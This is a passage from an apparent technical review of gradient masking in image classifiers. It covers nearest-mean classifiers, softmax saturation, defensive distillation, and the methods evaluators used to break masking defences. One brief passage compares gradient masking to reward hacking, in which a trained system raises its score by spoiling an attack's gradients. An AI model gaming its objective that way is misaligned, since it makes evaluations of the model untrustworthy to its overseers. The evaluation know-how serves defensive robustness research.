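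pⱼ = exp(−‖z − Wⱼ/2‖² + Bⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(−‖z − Wᵢ/2‖² + Bᵢ), where Bⱼ = bⱼ + ‖Wⱼ‖²/4

Expanding the squares confirms this. Each exponent becomes −‖z‖² + Wⱼ·z + bⱼ, and the factor exp(−‖z‖²) cancels from the numerator and denominator. An ordinary final layer is therefore a nearest-centre rule with centre Wⱼ/2 and an added bias Bⱼ for each class. Conversely, a nearest-mean classifier is a linear layer with weights 2μⱼ and biases −‖μⱼ‖², for which every Bⱼ is zero.

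The biases can move the boundary. Take a linear layer with weights (12, 0) and (−12, 0), and therefore centres (6, 0) and (−6, 0). If both biases are zero, the boundary runs midway between the centres, where the first feature is 0. If the first class has a bias of 24 instead, the boundary moves to −1, and the layer assigns the first class to inputs between −1 and 0 even though they lie closer to the second centre. The gradient of the score difference is (24, 0) in both cases. Training also sets the weights of an ordinary layer freely, so its centres need not be averages of anything. Lesort and colleagues observed that, as a result of this freedom, networks that learn classes in sequence ended up with longer weight vectors and larger biases for the newest classes than for the old ones, which makes the networks more likely to predict the newest classes.

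The identity considerably weakens the case for nearest-mean classifiers, because an attacker who reads the logits of any network with a linear final layer also gets constant gradients in feature space. The linear result holds only when the squared distance is scaled by the same factor for every class. Pang and colleagues, who used the identity in developing a defence with preset class centres, also treat classifiers in which this factor differs between classes. The ‖z‖² terms then no longer cancel, the boundary between two classes is a sphere, and the gradient of the score difference is zero at the sphere's centre.

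### How the softmax loses the gradient

The usual attack differentiates the cross-entropy, not the score difference. Its derivative with respect to each logit is, as noted earlier, the predicted probability minus the target:

∂CE/∂sⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ, where yⱼ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class

The list of values yⱼ is called the one-hot label. For the logits 5, 3 and 0 used earlier, with the first class true, the three derivatives are −0.124, 0.118 and 0.006. The derivatives always add up to zero, and each approaches zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1.

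In a nearest-mean classifier with a softmax on top, each score has the gradient 2(μⱼ − z). Multiplying these gradients by the derivatives above and adding them up gives the gradient of the loss. Because the derivatives sum to zero, z drops out:

∇_z CE = 2(Σⱼ pⱼμⱼ − μₜ)

The sum is the average of all the class means, weighted by their probabilities, so the gradient is twice the vector from the true class's mean to that average. As the classifier becomes certain of the true class, the average approaches that class's mean and the gradient approaches zero. Replacing the final layer with class means therefore does not prevent saturation, but using a loss without the softmax does.

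Standard training encourages saturation. With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. This keeps falling as m grows, so training can always lower the loss by moving the scores further apart. Pang and colleagues argue that the softmax pushes features with a low loss to spread out over the feature space, although batch normalisation, which is commonly used to rescale a network's intermediate values, stops them from drifting to infinity.

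A saturated softmax also hides how far apart the logits are. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) prove that at limited precision, once the highest probability has reached 1, raising the highest logit further does not change the output. They demonstrate this on ResNet-50, a standard image network, by altering a photograph of an arctic fox with no limit on the perturbation. Three altered versions produced identical probabilities, with "radio" at 1, although their highest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. No image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52.

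### A worked example with two means

Return to the means (6, 0) and (−6, 0), and let an input of the first class have the features (5, 1). Its squared distances are

- to the true mean: (5 − 6)² + 1² = 2
- to the other mean: (5 + 6)² + 1² = 122

The margin is 122 − 2 = 120, and its gradient is 2 × [(6, 0) − (−6, 0)] = (24, 0). The distance to the boundary is therefore 120 / 24 = 5. If the attacker could change the features directly, lowering the first one by slightly more than 5 would change the label.

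The softmax gives the other class a probability of about e⁻¹²⁰, or 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³. In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy gradient is (24, 0) multiplied by −e⁻¹²⁰, which a sign-based attack could still use. But the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the other class's probability as 0 and the true class's as 1, and the computed cross-entropy gradient is exactly (0, 0). The classifier's margin at the same point still has the gradient (24, 0).

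Rounding can make the gradient point in the wrong direction before it makes the gradient zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, but the rival's probability stays above zero until the margin reaches about 104. Between these values, only the rival's term contributes to the computed gradient. For instance, if we halve all the coordinates in the example, the means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the features are (2.5, 0.5) and the margin is 30. The cross-entropy gradient should be proportional to (−12, 0), but the computed one is proportional to (−11, −1). The second entry should be zero, yet an attack that uses only signs gives it as much weight as the first. With the original coordinates, 64-bit arithmetic would keep e⁻¹²⁰ above zero but still round the true class's probability to 1, so the gradient's direction would still be wrong.

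How soon a classifier saturates depends on the scale of its features. Dividing every coordinate in the original example by four leaves all labels unchanged but reduces the margin to 7.5. The rival's probability is then about 0.0006, and the cross-entropy gradient is usable. iCaRL rescales all features and means to length one, so no squared distance can exceed 4. With two classes, a softmax over those distances would give the less likely class a probability of at least 1.8%, so it could not saturate.

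### Ballot classifiers that saturate

Margins large enough to cause underflow do occur in trained networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* examines networks that decide from a 40 × 50 pixel image whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One training set contained 42,679 images of blank and filled bubbles. A second added about 424,000 artificial borderline marks, called swatches. The researchers ran PGD for 20 steps on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles and counted how often every entry of the pixel gradient was exactly zero.

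For a ResNet-20 trained without swatches, this happened on the first step for all 1,000 images. For a small three-layer network trained on the same images, it happened for all 500 filled bubbles but none of the blank ones. On the blank bubbles, the small network gave the wrong class an average probability of about 10⁻²¹, well within the range of 32-bit numbers. A linear support vector machine, the simplest model in the comparison, never had a zero gradient on these bubbles.

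To find the cause, the authors recalculated the last layer of the ResNet-20 by hand for two similar-looking swatches. One had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave the wrong class a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and left the gradient intact. The other had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and its gradient was zero. The authors attributed this to underflow, but their explanation is incomplete because the wrong class's probability was about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which is still above the smallest number the 32-bit format can hold. However, it is below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, where the format begins to lose digits, and some hardware and software replace numbers in that range with zero to save time. That would explain the result and mean that saturation can begin at a margin of about 87 instead of 104.

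To fix this, they attacked the logits, using only the numerator of the DLR loss, which is the negative of the margin. With two classes, its derivatives with respect to the logits are −1 and 1, however confident the classifier is. The table shows robust accuracy under APGD with each loss as the limit ε grows.

| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
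|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, no swatches | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, no swatches | Modified DLR | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with swatches | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, with swatches | Modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three-layer network, with swatches | Cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
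| Three-layer network, with swatches | Modified DLR | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 255/255 the perturbation is effectively unlimited, yet the cross-entropy attack left all three networks with an accuracy of 50% or more. The modified loss reduced their accuracy to zero. The support vector machine and one of two transformers in the study did not saturate in the same way, and for them the two losses gave almost the same results.

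Of the two ResNet-20 networks, the one trained with swatches has no robustness even at 4/255, while the one trained without them withstands both attacks up to 8/255. The second network's perfect score under the cross-entropy attack was not evidence of robustness, because its cross-entropy gradient was zero for every image tested. However, the better attack did not lower that score at small limits.

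Gradients that are exactly zero at the starting point don't explain the whole failure either. The ResNet-20 trained with swatches had them for only 179 of the 1,000 bubbles, but the cross-entropy attack failed on about 645 at larger limits. Perhaps a larger limit, which also lets APGD take larger steps, moves the search into regions where the network is saturated again. The authors caution that starting from a random point doesn't reliably solve the problem, because zero gradients can also appear after the first step.

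### Saturation as a by-product of a defence

Saturation had already spoiled an early version of *SOAR*, a defence by Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020). They wanted to avoid the extra computation of training on adversarial examples, so they estimated the highest loss near each training image from the slope and curvature of the loss at that image, and added this estimate to the training loss as a penalty.

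In their analysis of a simple linear classifier, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is (p − y)w, where p is the predicted probability of the positive class, y is the label (0 or 1) and w is the weight vector. The curvature is proportional to p(1 − p). Both vanish when the classifier is correct and fully confident, and so does the penalty. Training can therefore remove the penalty by making the network more confident without making it more robust.

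This apparently happened on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues also computed the penalty at a random point near the image and at the point reached after one attack step, where the network is less confident. They attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 and then with examples made on an undefended network.

| Where the penalty is computed | Average confidence | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on transferred examples |
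|---|---|---|---|
| At the image | 99.99% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| At a random point nearby | 99.98% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
| After one attack step | 97.71% | 56.06% | 79.25% |

The first two versions look almost immune to a white-box attack but misclassify adversarial examples made without any knowledge of them. An undefended network had an average confidence of 98.11%, and raising that to 99.99% was enough to turn a network that PGD breaks easily into one on which it hardly works. Ma and colleagues also counted how many of the pixel gradient's 3,072 entries were nonzero. The average was 1,043 for the version with the penalty computed at the image, 3,069 for the version with the attack step, and 3,072 for an adversarially trained network.

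By this count, the version with the attack step had lost almost none of its gradient, but the cross-entropy attack was still unreliable. The defence's accuracy was 53.40% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 18.25% under APGD with the DLR loss, which is computed from the logits. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 41.57% and 38.99%. The new defence was therefore about 12 points better than adversarial training under the cross-entropy attack, but about 21 points worse under the DLR attack.

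## Whether a linear output guarantees usable gradients

A nearest-mean classifier that compares squared distances has score differences whose gradient in feature space never shrinks. One might conclude that attacks on such a classifier can be trusted. That conclusion needs four steps:

1. The differences between class scores are linear in the features.
2. Their gradient with respect to the features therefore does not vanish.
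3. The attacker therefore has a usable gradient with respect to the input.
4. The robustness that an attack measures is therefore real.

Researchers who build classifiers on class means mostly defend them on grounds other than usable gradients. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) argues that if the data form Gaussian clusters whose centres are as far apart as possible, a linear discriminant classifier has the best robustness. Ali, Migliorati and colleagues come closer in *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training*, where they shape the features so that the optimal boundary is flat, but they too want well-separated, compact classes. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016) uses the nearest-centroid rule as a baseline and shows that the strength of adversarial examples for a linear classifier depends on the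 angle between the classifier and that rule.

Papers on class-mean defences that address masking do so with experiments. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) ran PGD with more steps, with random starts and with the defence's own training loss. Mygdalis and Pitas (2023), in *Exploiting One-Class Classification Optimization Objectives for Increasing Adversarial Robustness*, tested only on adversarial examples made on other networks, reasoning that this excludes any robustness due to obfuscated gradients. None of these papers argues that its measured robustness is real because its output is linear. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra come closest to this argument with a claim about training, discussed below with radial basis scores.

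### Squared distance and a shared metric

The score differences are linear only because the ‖z‖² terms cancel, and they don't cancel for plain distances. The gradient of the margin is then

∇_z(‖z − μⱼ‖ − ‖z − μₜ‖) = (z − μⱼ)/‖z − μⱼ‖ − (z − μₜ)/‖z − μₜ‖

Both terms are unit vectors pointing towards z, one from each mean. In the earlier example with means (6, 0) and (−6, 0), the gradient was zero at (7, 0) because the two vectors are identical there. At (7, 0.1) the gradient is about (0.005, −0.092), so an attacker who follows it downhill moves the features sideways almost 19 times as fast as towards the other mean. Between the means, the vectors point in opposite directions and the gradient has its maximum length of 2. Far from both means, the vectors are nearly parallel, and at (0, 100) the gradient's length is only 0.12.

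Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, uses the negative plain distance as the logit. Under APGD on CIFAR-10, a normally trained ResNet-34 with this output kept high accuracy, while the accuracy of the same network with an ordinary final layer collapsed. Wang concludes that the distance rule is inherently robust. But the comparison relies on APGD alone, and the gradient of this kind of score can vanish.

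Wang's theoretical explanation is that perturbing the features changes a distance by a smaller percentage than it changes an inner product. However, these percentages do not determine labels. If two scores are 10 and 8, a drop of 1 in the first is a 10% change. Adding 990 to both scores makes the same drop a 0.1% change without changing any label. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers only single logits and leaves open the effect on the overall prediction.

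Squaring the distances is not enough if each class has its own metric. Suppose the score of class j is −σⱼ‖z − μⱼ‖², where σⱼ is larger for a more tightly clustered class. The gradient of the score difference is then

2(σₜμₜ − σⱼμⱼ) − 2(σₜ − σⱼ)z

which depends on z unless the two factors are equal. With the same two means, σₜ = 2 and σⱼ = 1, it is zero at (18, 0), where the margin reaches its maximum of 288. At the true class's own mean, however, it is still (24, 0), so features that stay close to their mean keep a usable gradient. A full covariance matrix for each class has the same effect as the factors σ, with curved boundaries of other shapes. If all classes share one matrix, the quadratic terms cancel and the differences are linear again, which is why the method is called linear discriminant analysis.

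If features are rescaled to length one, as in iCaRL, the squared distance to a mean of length one becomes 2 − 2μⱼ·z/‖z‖, which is linear in the rescaled features but not in the original features z. Changing the length of z no longer changes any score, so the gradient with respect to z has no component along z. If the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and z is (5, 0), the gradient without rescaling lies entirely along z, so with rescaling it is zero.

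### Radial basis scores

A radial basis function depends only on the distance from a fixed point. The common choice for a class score is exp(−‖z − μⱼ‖²), which is 1 at the mean and falls quickly towards zero. It ranks the classes exactly as the squared distance does, but its gradient is

−2(z − μⱼ) exp(−‖z − μⱼ‖²)

and the exponential shrinks much faster than the distance grows. Take features (6, 11) with the usual means. The squared distances are 121 and 265, their difference is 144, and its gradient is (24, 0). In 32-bit arithmetic both exponentials round to zero, so the gradient is zero and the two classes are tied. At (5, 1), used earlier, only the rival's score rounds to zero. The gradient of the difference is then about (0.27, −0.27), which contains no information about where the rival is. An attacker who follows it moves the features as far sideways as towards the other mean.

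Taking logarithms before comparing the scores fixes this, since the logarithm of exp(−‖z − μⱼ‖²) is the negative squared distance. In exact arithmetic, comparing the ratio of two radial basis scores is equivalent. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han, 2017) studied a related problem in support vector machines whose scores measure similarity to stored training points. Making the similarity function less smooth made them more robust to gradient descent, and Han designed another attack that optimises the ratio of the class decision functions instead.

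Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, wanted to revive networks with a radial basis output, which they describe as a generalisation of nearest-centroid classifiers. They blame the neglect of these networks on a widespread belief that their gradients vanish. This belief concerns the gradients that adjust the weights in training. LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits, had such an output, and its designers needed several tricks to train it. One of its losses, with dⱼ for the squared distance to the centre of class j, was

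dₜ + log(e^(−λ) + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ))

When the true class is clearly the nearest and dₜ is below λ, the logarithm is close to −dₜ and the two terms cancel. There is then almost nothing to learn from that image, just as with a saturated softmax. Habib Zadeh and colleagues replace this loss with

dₜ + Σ max(0, λ − dⱼ), with the sum over all j ≠ t

which keeps pulling the features towards their own centre however far away the rivals are.

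This solves the training problem they describe, but it doesn't give the attacker a good loss. Once every rival centre is further away than λ, the second part of the loss is flat. Raising the loss then only pushes the features away from their own centre, and if the features lie exactly on that centre, the attacker gets no direction. Their networks also reject any input that is too far from every centre, so a push in no particular direction may end in a rejection instead of a wrong label. In several of their tests, average confidence in the right class on original images was over 10¹⁰⁰ times the average confidence in the wrong class on successful adversarial images, while the largest number the 32-bit format can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

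### The margin, the loss and the label

If the classifier uses squared distances and the same metric for every class, the second step holds for the margin. It does not hold for the cross-entropy, which can saturate, or for the label, which is piecewise constant.

An attacker who starts from the label can easily end up with saturation again. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point. It replaced this choice with a vote in which each training point z has a weight proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖²), where x is the input, to get a gradient. FGSM on this smoothed version produced examples that the classifier mislabelled. Applying the same smoothing to class means gives a softmax over negative squared distances, which saturates when the margin is large. Dividing the squared distances by a large enough number,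 called the temperature, avoids this without changing any label.

*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) builds a smoothed version, with a temperature, of Fuzzy ARTMAP, a classifier that assigns labels by the best match among stored categories. The paper concludes that, in general, an attack's objective has to match how the model predicts. This is easy to get wrong with class means. iCaRL predicts from class means and uses its conventional output layer only in training, so an attack on that layer's cross-entropy targets the wrong classifier.

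### From features to the input

The attacker changes the input, not the features. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ(sₜ − sⱼ) = Jᵀ ∇_z(sₜ − sⱼ) = 2Jᵀ(μₜ − μⱼ)

Here J is the Jacobian of the feature extractor, the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every input value, and the superscript T means that its rows and columns are swapped. The vector μₜ − μⱼ is constant, but J varies with the input and depends on every step before the final one.

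Suppose the input is a single number x, the features are (6 tanh(20x), 1), and the means are again (6, 0) and (−6, 0). At x = 0.5 the features are almost exactly (6, 1). The squared distances to the means are 1 and 145, so the margin is 144, and its gradient with respect to the features is (24, 0). The derivative of the first feature is 120 × (1 − tanh²(20x)), which is about 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ at x = 0.5, and the second feature is constant. In exact arithmetic the input gradient is therefore 24 × 9.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, which a sign-based attack could use. In 32-bit arithmetic tanh(10) rounds to 1, so the computed derivative and the input gradient are both exactly zero. The label still changes as soon as x falls below 0, and at x = −0.01 the margin is about −28.

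In this example, switching to 64-bit arithmetic restores the gradient. A random start might also work. If the attacker can move x by up to 0.51, about 45% of starting points lie below x = 0.45, where the 32-bit gradient is nonzero and leads to the boundary. Changing the loss makes no difference, because the gradient of any loss computed from the features is multiplied by the same Jacobian.

LeNet-5 has a similar construction, with a layer of tanh units directly before its distances. Its designers chose the scale of those units to keep them away from saturation, and Habib Zadeh and colleagues removed the units because they can cause vanishing gradients. In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) examined a network with saturated hidden units, in which over 98% of the pixel gradient's entries were exactly zero. Thermometer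 encoding, test-time randomness and long chains of repeated processing also act before the final step, so the input gradient still depends on them when that step is a nearest-mean rule.

Training may produce such an extractor by itself. Gomes reports a comparison between gradient masking and reward hacking, in which a learning system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. A defence trained to resist a particular attack can lower its loss by spoiling that attack's gradients. Fixing the form of the last step does not prevent the rest of the network from learning to do this.

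The formula also assumes that the means stay fixed while the attacker changes the input. Wang proposes a second, hybrid classifier whose means can change with the input. It mixes stored class means with temporary ones computed from the current batch of images, using labels predicted by an ordinary final layer. A small change to an image can change its predicted label and make the temporary means jump, and the gradient used in training only approximates this process. Wang acknowledges that this obfuscates the gradients, even though the classifier still ends by comparing distances.

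### Nonzero gradients that mislead

Even if the extractor does nothing, so the attacker can change the features directly, the gradient of the margin may lead to a boundary that isn't the nearest. Suppose the true class has its mean at (0, 0), and two rivals, A and B, have theirs at (4, 0) and (0, 10). An input with features (0, 4) has squared distances of 16 to the true mean, 32 to A and 36 to B. A is the highest-scoring rival, so following the margin's gradient takes the attacker towards A's boundary, which is 2 away, although B's is only 1 away.

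If the attacker may move the features by 1.5, following the margin's gradient leads to (1.5, 4), which is still classified correctly, while moving towards B leads to (0, 5.5), which is misclassified. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, this gradient is masked because it does not align with the direction to the nearest adversarial example, even though the scores are squared distances and the gradient has a length of 8. The attacker can avoid the problem by running a separate targeted attack for each rival.

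Cross-entropy has the opposite weakness, because it averages over the rivals. Suppose K class means add up to zero, and all the wrong classes are equally likely. The gradient from the previous section then simplifies to

∇_z CE = −2(1 − pₜ) · K/(K − 1) · μₜ

For features near the true mean, this direction leads straight back to the origin. With ten means of length 1, spaced equally far apart, the origin is 1 away from the true mean, while the boundary with any single rival is only 0.75 away. An attacker who heads for the origin therefore has to go a third further than necessary. In practice, small differences between the rivals will eventually bend the path of an attack that takes many steps towards one of them, but FGSM takes only one straight step and can't change course.

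*Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) observed this pattern in a ResNet-50 with two-dimensional features, trained on CIFAR-10. The attack gradient pointed to the origin when the features were closely aligned with their class centre, and the perturbed features could stay in the correct region. It pointed to the decision boundary when they were poorly aligned. On ImageNet, attacks succeeded less often against well-aligned features, and regularised networks had more of these features. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) found that training at a higher temperature leaves an input's features almost equally far from the centres of all the wrong classes. The gradient then points towards all of those centres, which makes the best attack direction hard to find. In both cases, part of the apparent gain in robustness may come from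 the choice of loss.

The feature extractor can also make gradients misleading. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a network trained against PGD whose gradients were small but correct on the surface where the data lie, and pointed in unhelpful directions just off it. FGSM still worked because it takes one large step in the initial direction. An attack that recomputes the gradient after a small step would follow a misleading direction. Raghunathan and colleagues say that defences that try to make the gradient small at the training points cause a similar effect, in which the loss surface curves sharply near those points.

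An attack direction computed without gradients can help check whether a model's gradients are usable. *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* (2022), which replaces the softmax with a polynomial function, includes an attack that moves an input towards a precomputed average of the target class. This keeps the attack from drifting into regions far from any data, where the model's confidence is low. The paper also includes an iterated gradient attack run for very many steps to try to rule out obfuscation.

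### A fair test is not a passed test

If all these conditions hold and the attacker has a gradient that leads directly to the nearest adversarial example, the attack is likely to succeed wherever success is possible. A usable gradient therefore makes a measured robust accuracy more believable, but it is no reason to expect that accuracy to be high.

When a linear classifier takes raw pixels, its score differences are linear in the input, so nothing can mask the margin's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression still misclassified 99% of its adversarial images. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that if the average images of two classes lie close together, any linear classifier that makes few errors must have low robustness. For example, in a nearest-mean classifier on pixels, two class means might differ by 0.1 in each of the 3,072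 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An image exactly on its own class mean is then misclassified once every value has moved slightly more than 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 levels, towards the other mean. The attacker can tell which way to move each value from the signs of the gradient.

The tanh example is the reverse: the gradient is useless, but within a small limit the label is safe. The first feature can't change faster than 120 times as fast as x, and the boundary is 6 away in feature space. No change to x smaller than 6/120 = 0.05 can therefore alter the label. In general, if L is an upper limit on how fast the extractor can stretch distances, and two class means are μₜ and μⱼ, an attacker needs a perturbation of Euclidean length at least

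(sₜ − sⱼ) / (2L‖μₜ − μⱼ‖)

to make class j overtake the true class. The smallest such value over all rivals is a guaranteed lower bound for that input. It is a cautious one, since the real distance in the example is 0.5, ten times as far. For a deep network the problem is to find a small enough L.

An advantage of the nearest-mean rule is that its boundaries have simple shapes, which permit exact calculation. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives methods for computing the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly, and lower bounds on it, for classifiers that use the nearest stored prototype. The methods cover several measures of perturbation size, including a perceptual one. Such a calculation proves that no adversarial example exists within the bound, whether or not an attacker could follow a gradient.

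An experiment that rules out one form of gradient masking does not rule out the others. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* found almost the same accuracy whether PGD maximised cross-entropy or the defence's own loss, and concluded that the model was robust and its gradients were not obfuscated. The comparison shows that switching between these two losses doesn't help the attacker, but the gradients of both pass through the same feature extractor, so a defect there would affect both attacks. Mygdalis and Pitas avoid the defended model's gradients by using adversarial examples from networks with different weights, but those examples may transfer badly.

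### An obstacle the attacker could already avoid

A more basic objection applies even to a nearest-mean classifier with a well-behaved extractor. Pang and colleagues' identity implies that the logit differences of an ordinary final layer also have constant gradients with respect to the features, and a white-box attacker who finds cross-entropy saturated can use the margin as the loss instead. The nearest-mean rule therefore removes only an obstacle that the attacker could already avoid. Any obstacles in the extractor remain, and changing the loss does not avoid them.

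Evaluators have long known how to get around a softmax that masks gradients. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) tested ensembles that average the probabilities of several adversarially trained models. Because the softmax inside each model could have masked the gradients, the paper also removed it and ran PGD on each model's logit margin, doubling the number of steps until the accuracy stopped falling.

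The best argument for the nearest-mean rule is that evaluators often forget to attack the logits, and a classifier whose scores are plain squared distances might spare them that mistake. The zero gradients in *Busting the Paper Ballot* came from an attack on cross-entropy, and were no longer an obstacle when the attack used logits. Tramèr and colleagues describe a worse case, a defence that combines several classifiers trained on different tasks. Its code took the logarithm of the combined result and fed that into a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy then took another logarithm. They suspected that this numerically unstable chain caused the gradient problems. The defence's original evaluation had reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a limit at which an attacker can turn any picture uniform grey, and had presented the way accuracy fell with ε as evidence against gradient masking.

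Evaluators avoid this problem with a nearest-mean classifier only if they base the attack on score differences instead of the cross-entropy. They can do the same for a network with an ordinary final layer, without replacing that layer.

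## How masking defences were broken

Masking leaves the adversarial examples in place, so attackers can still find them by other methods. When the softmax saturates, they can compute the loss from the logits. When one step of the model has no useful derivative, they can substitute the derivative of a similar function during backpropagation. They can also average gradients over many runs of a randomised defence, build examples on a surrogate model, or use only the scores or labels the model returns. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers used all of these methods against defences that had looked strong.

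### Defensive distillation

In distillation, one network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) turned this into a defence. It uses two networks of the same design and a softmax with a temperature T:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ/T) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/T)

The defender takes four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as T = 100.
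2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Train a second network at T = 100 to reproduce those probabilities.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The drop in temperature after training causes the masking. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network has to learn logits about 100 times as large as usual to give confident answers. At T = 1 the softmax no longer shrinks them, so where an ordinary network has logits of 5, 3 and 0, the distilled one has about 500, 300 and 0. The second class then gets a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero.

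*Distillation as a Defense* had measured how distillation changes the gradient. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 8 had an average gradient size below 10⁻⁴⁰ in the ordinary network, compared with 7,908 in the network distilled at T = 100. The paper took this as a sign that the model had become smoother around the data. However, multiplying every logit by 100 also makes the gradient vanish, without moving any decision boundary.

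Defensive distillation looked very strong at first, cutting the success rate of an attack that alters as few pixels as possible from about 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped FGSM. Carlini and Wagner broke it the same month in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*.

Carlini and Wagner first worked out why the few-pixel attack failed on distilled networks. The attack picks the pixels that most favour a chosen target class. The gradients vanish if it uses the probabilities to choose them, and if it uses the logits instead, it gives every class equal importance. It may then reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because the pixel also raises another class's logit from −100 to −85, even though that class remains very unlikely. Distillation magnifies both the logits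 and this error. On Carlini and Wagner's own networks, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

The main change to the attack was to divide the logits by T before applying the softmax, which restores the gradient. On MNIST, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undefended network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and needed more pixels. The attack had been tuned to distilled networks, so these results don't show that distillation does harm, but they give no sign of a benefit.

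Their next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced the attack that made the logit difference a standard loss. The attack searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds by trying different weightings of perturbation size against the loss. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which uses a similar loss, explains why inflated logits do not stop this kind of attack. The loss depends on only two logits, the target's and the highest of the others, and the attacker can reduce their difference to zero however large it is. Distillation multiplies both the margin and its gradient by about 100, so the distance to the boundary stays roughly the same.

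At T = 100, this attack succeeded on every image from MNIST and CIFAR-10, whether Carlini and Wagner measured the perturbation by the number of pixels changed, by Euclidean length or by the largest single change. Distilled networks required slightly larger perturbations than ordinary ones by the first two measures, and about the same size by the third. Adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence also fooled the distilled one, so the attacker did not need the distilled network.

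Carlini and Wagner wrote that they did not know why FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a simple targeted version of the gradient sign method gets past distillation. A possible reason is the form of the cross-entropy's derivative, pⱼ − yⱼ. When the softmax gives the true class a probability of 1, this derivative is zero in an untargeted attack, where y marks the true class. In a targeted attack, y marks the target class instead, so the derivative is 1 for the true class and −1 for the target, and the attacker gets the full gradient of the difference between their logits.

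This works if the software computes the cross-entropy directly from the logits. If it computes the probabilities first, the target's probability rounds to zero and its logarithm is undefined. That may be why several targeted attacks failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

The Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label, also broke distillation. Each round of its search starts with a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original picture the same. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves slightly closer to the original and checks the label again. It repeats these rounds until it can get no closer. On a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label, so the attack shortens them when far fewer do and lengthens them otherwise.

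Brendel and colleagues ran the attack on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. By their figures, the median perturbation was about 8% longer than for ordinary networks on MNIST and about 50% longer on CIFAR-10. They call these sizes fairly similar, which understates the CIFAR-10 difference, but even there the typical change to a colour value was less than one of the 255 levels. FGSM failed completely on both distilled networks.

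### Saturated networks

Distillation saturates the softmax at the end of the network. In 2017, Nayebi and Ganguli proposed saturating the hidden layers as well, an idea they took from biology. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes each hidden unit to the flat part of its response curve. For a sigmoid unit, that means an output very close to 0 or 1.

Brendel and Bethge trained small three-layer networks with this penalty. A saturated sigmoid network classified 97.2% of ordinary images correctly and 96.6% after FGSM, while the same network without the penalty fell to 2.5%. For 97.9% of the images, every element of the saturated network's gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. On the remaining images, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time, even though the nonzero elements were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network.

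The derivatives here vanish inside the network, so changing the loss does not help. Brendel and Bethge instead lowered the gain of the sigmoids, the factor that multiplies their input, but only while computing the gradient. When a sigmoid's input is 40, its output rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and its computed derivative is zero. With a tenth of the gain, the output is 0.98 and the derivative is about 0.0018, which is large enough for the attacker to use.

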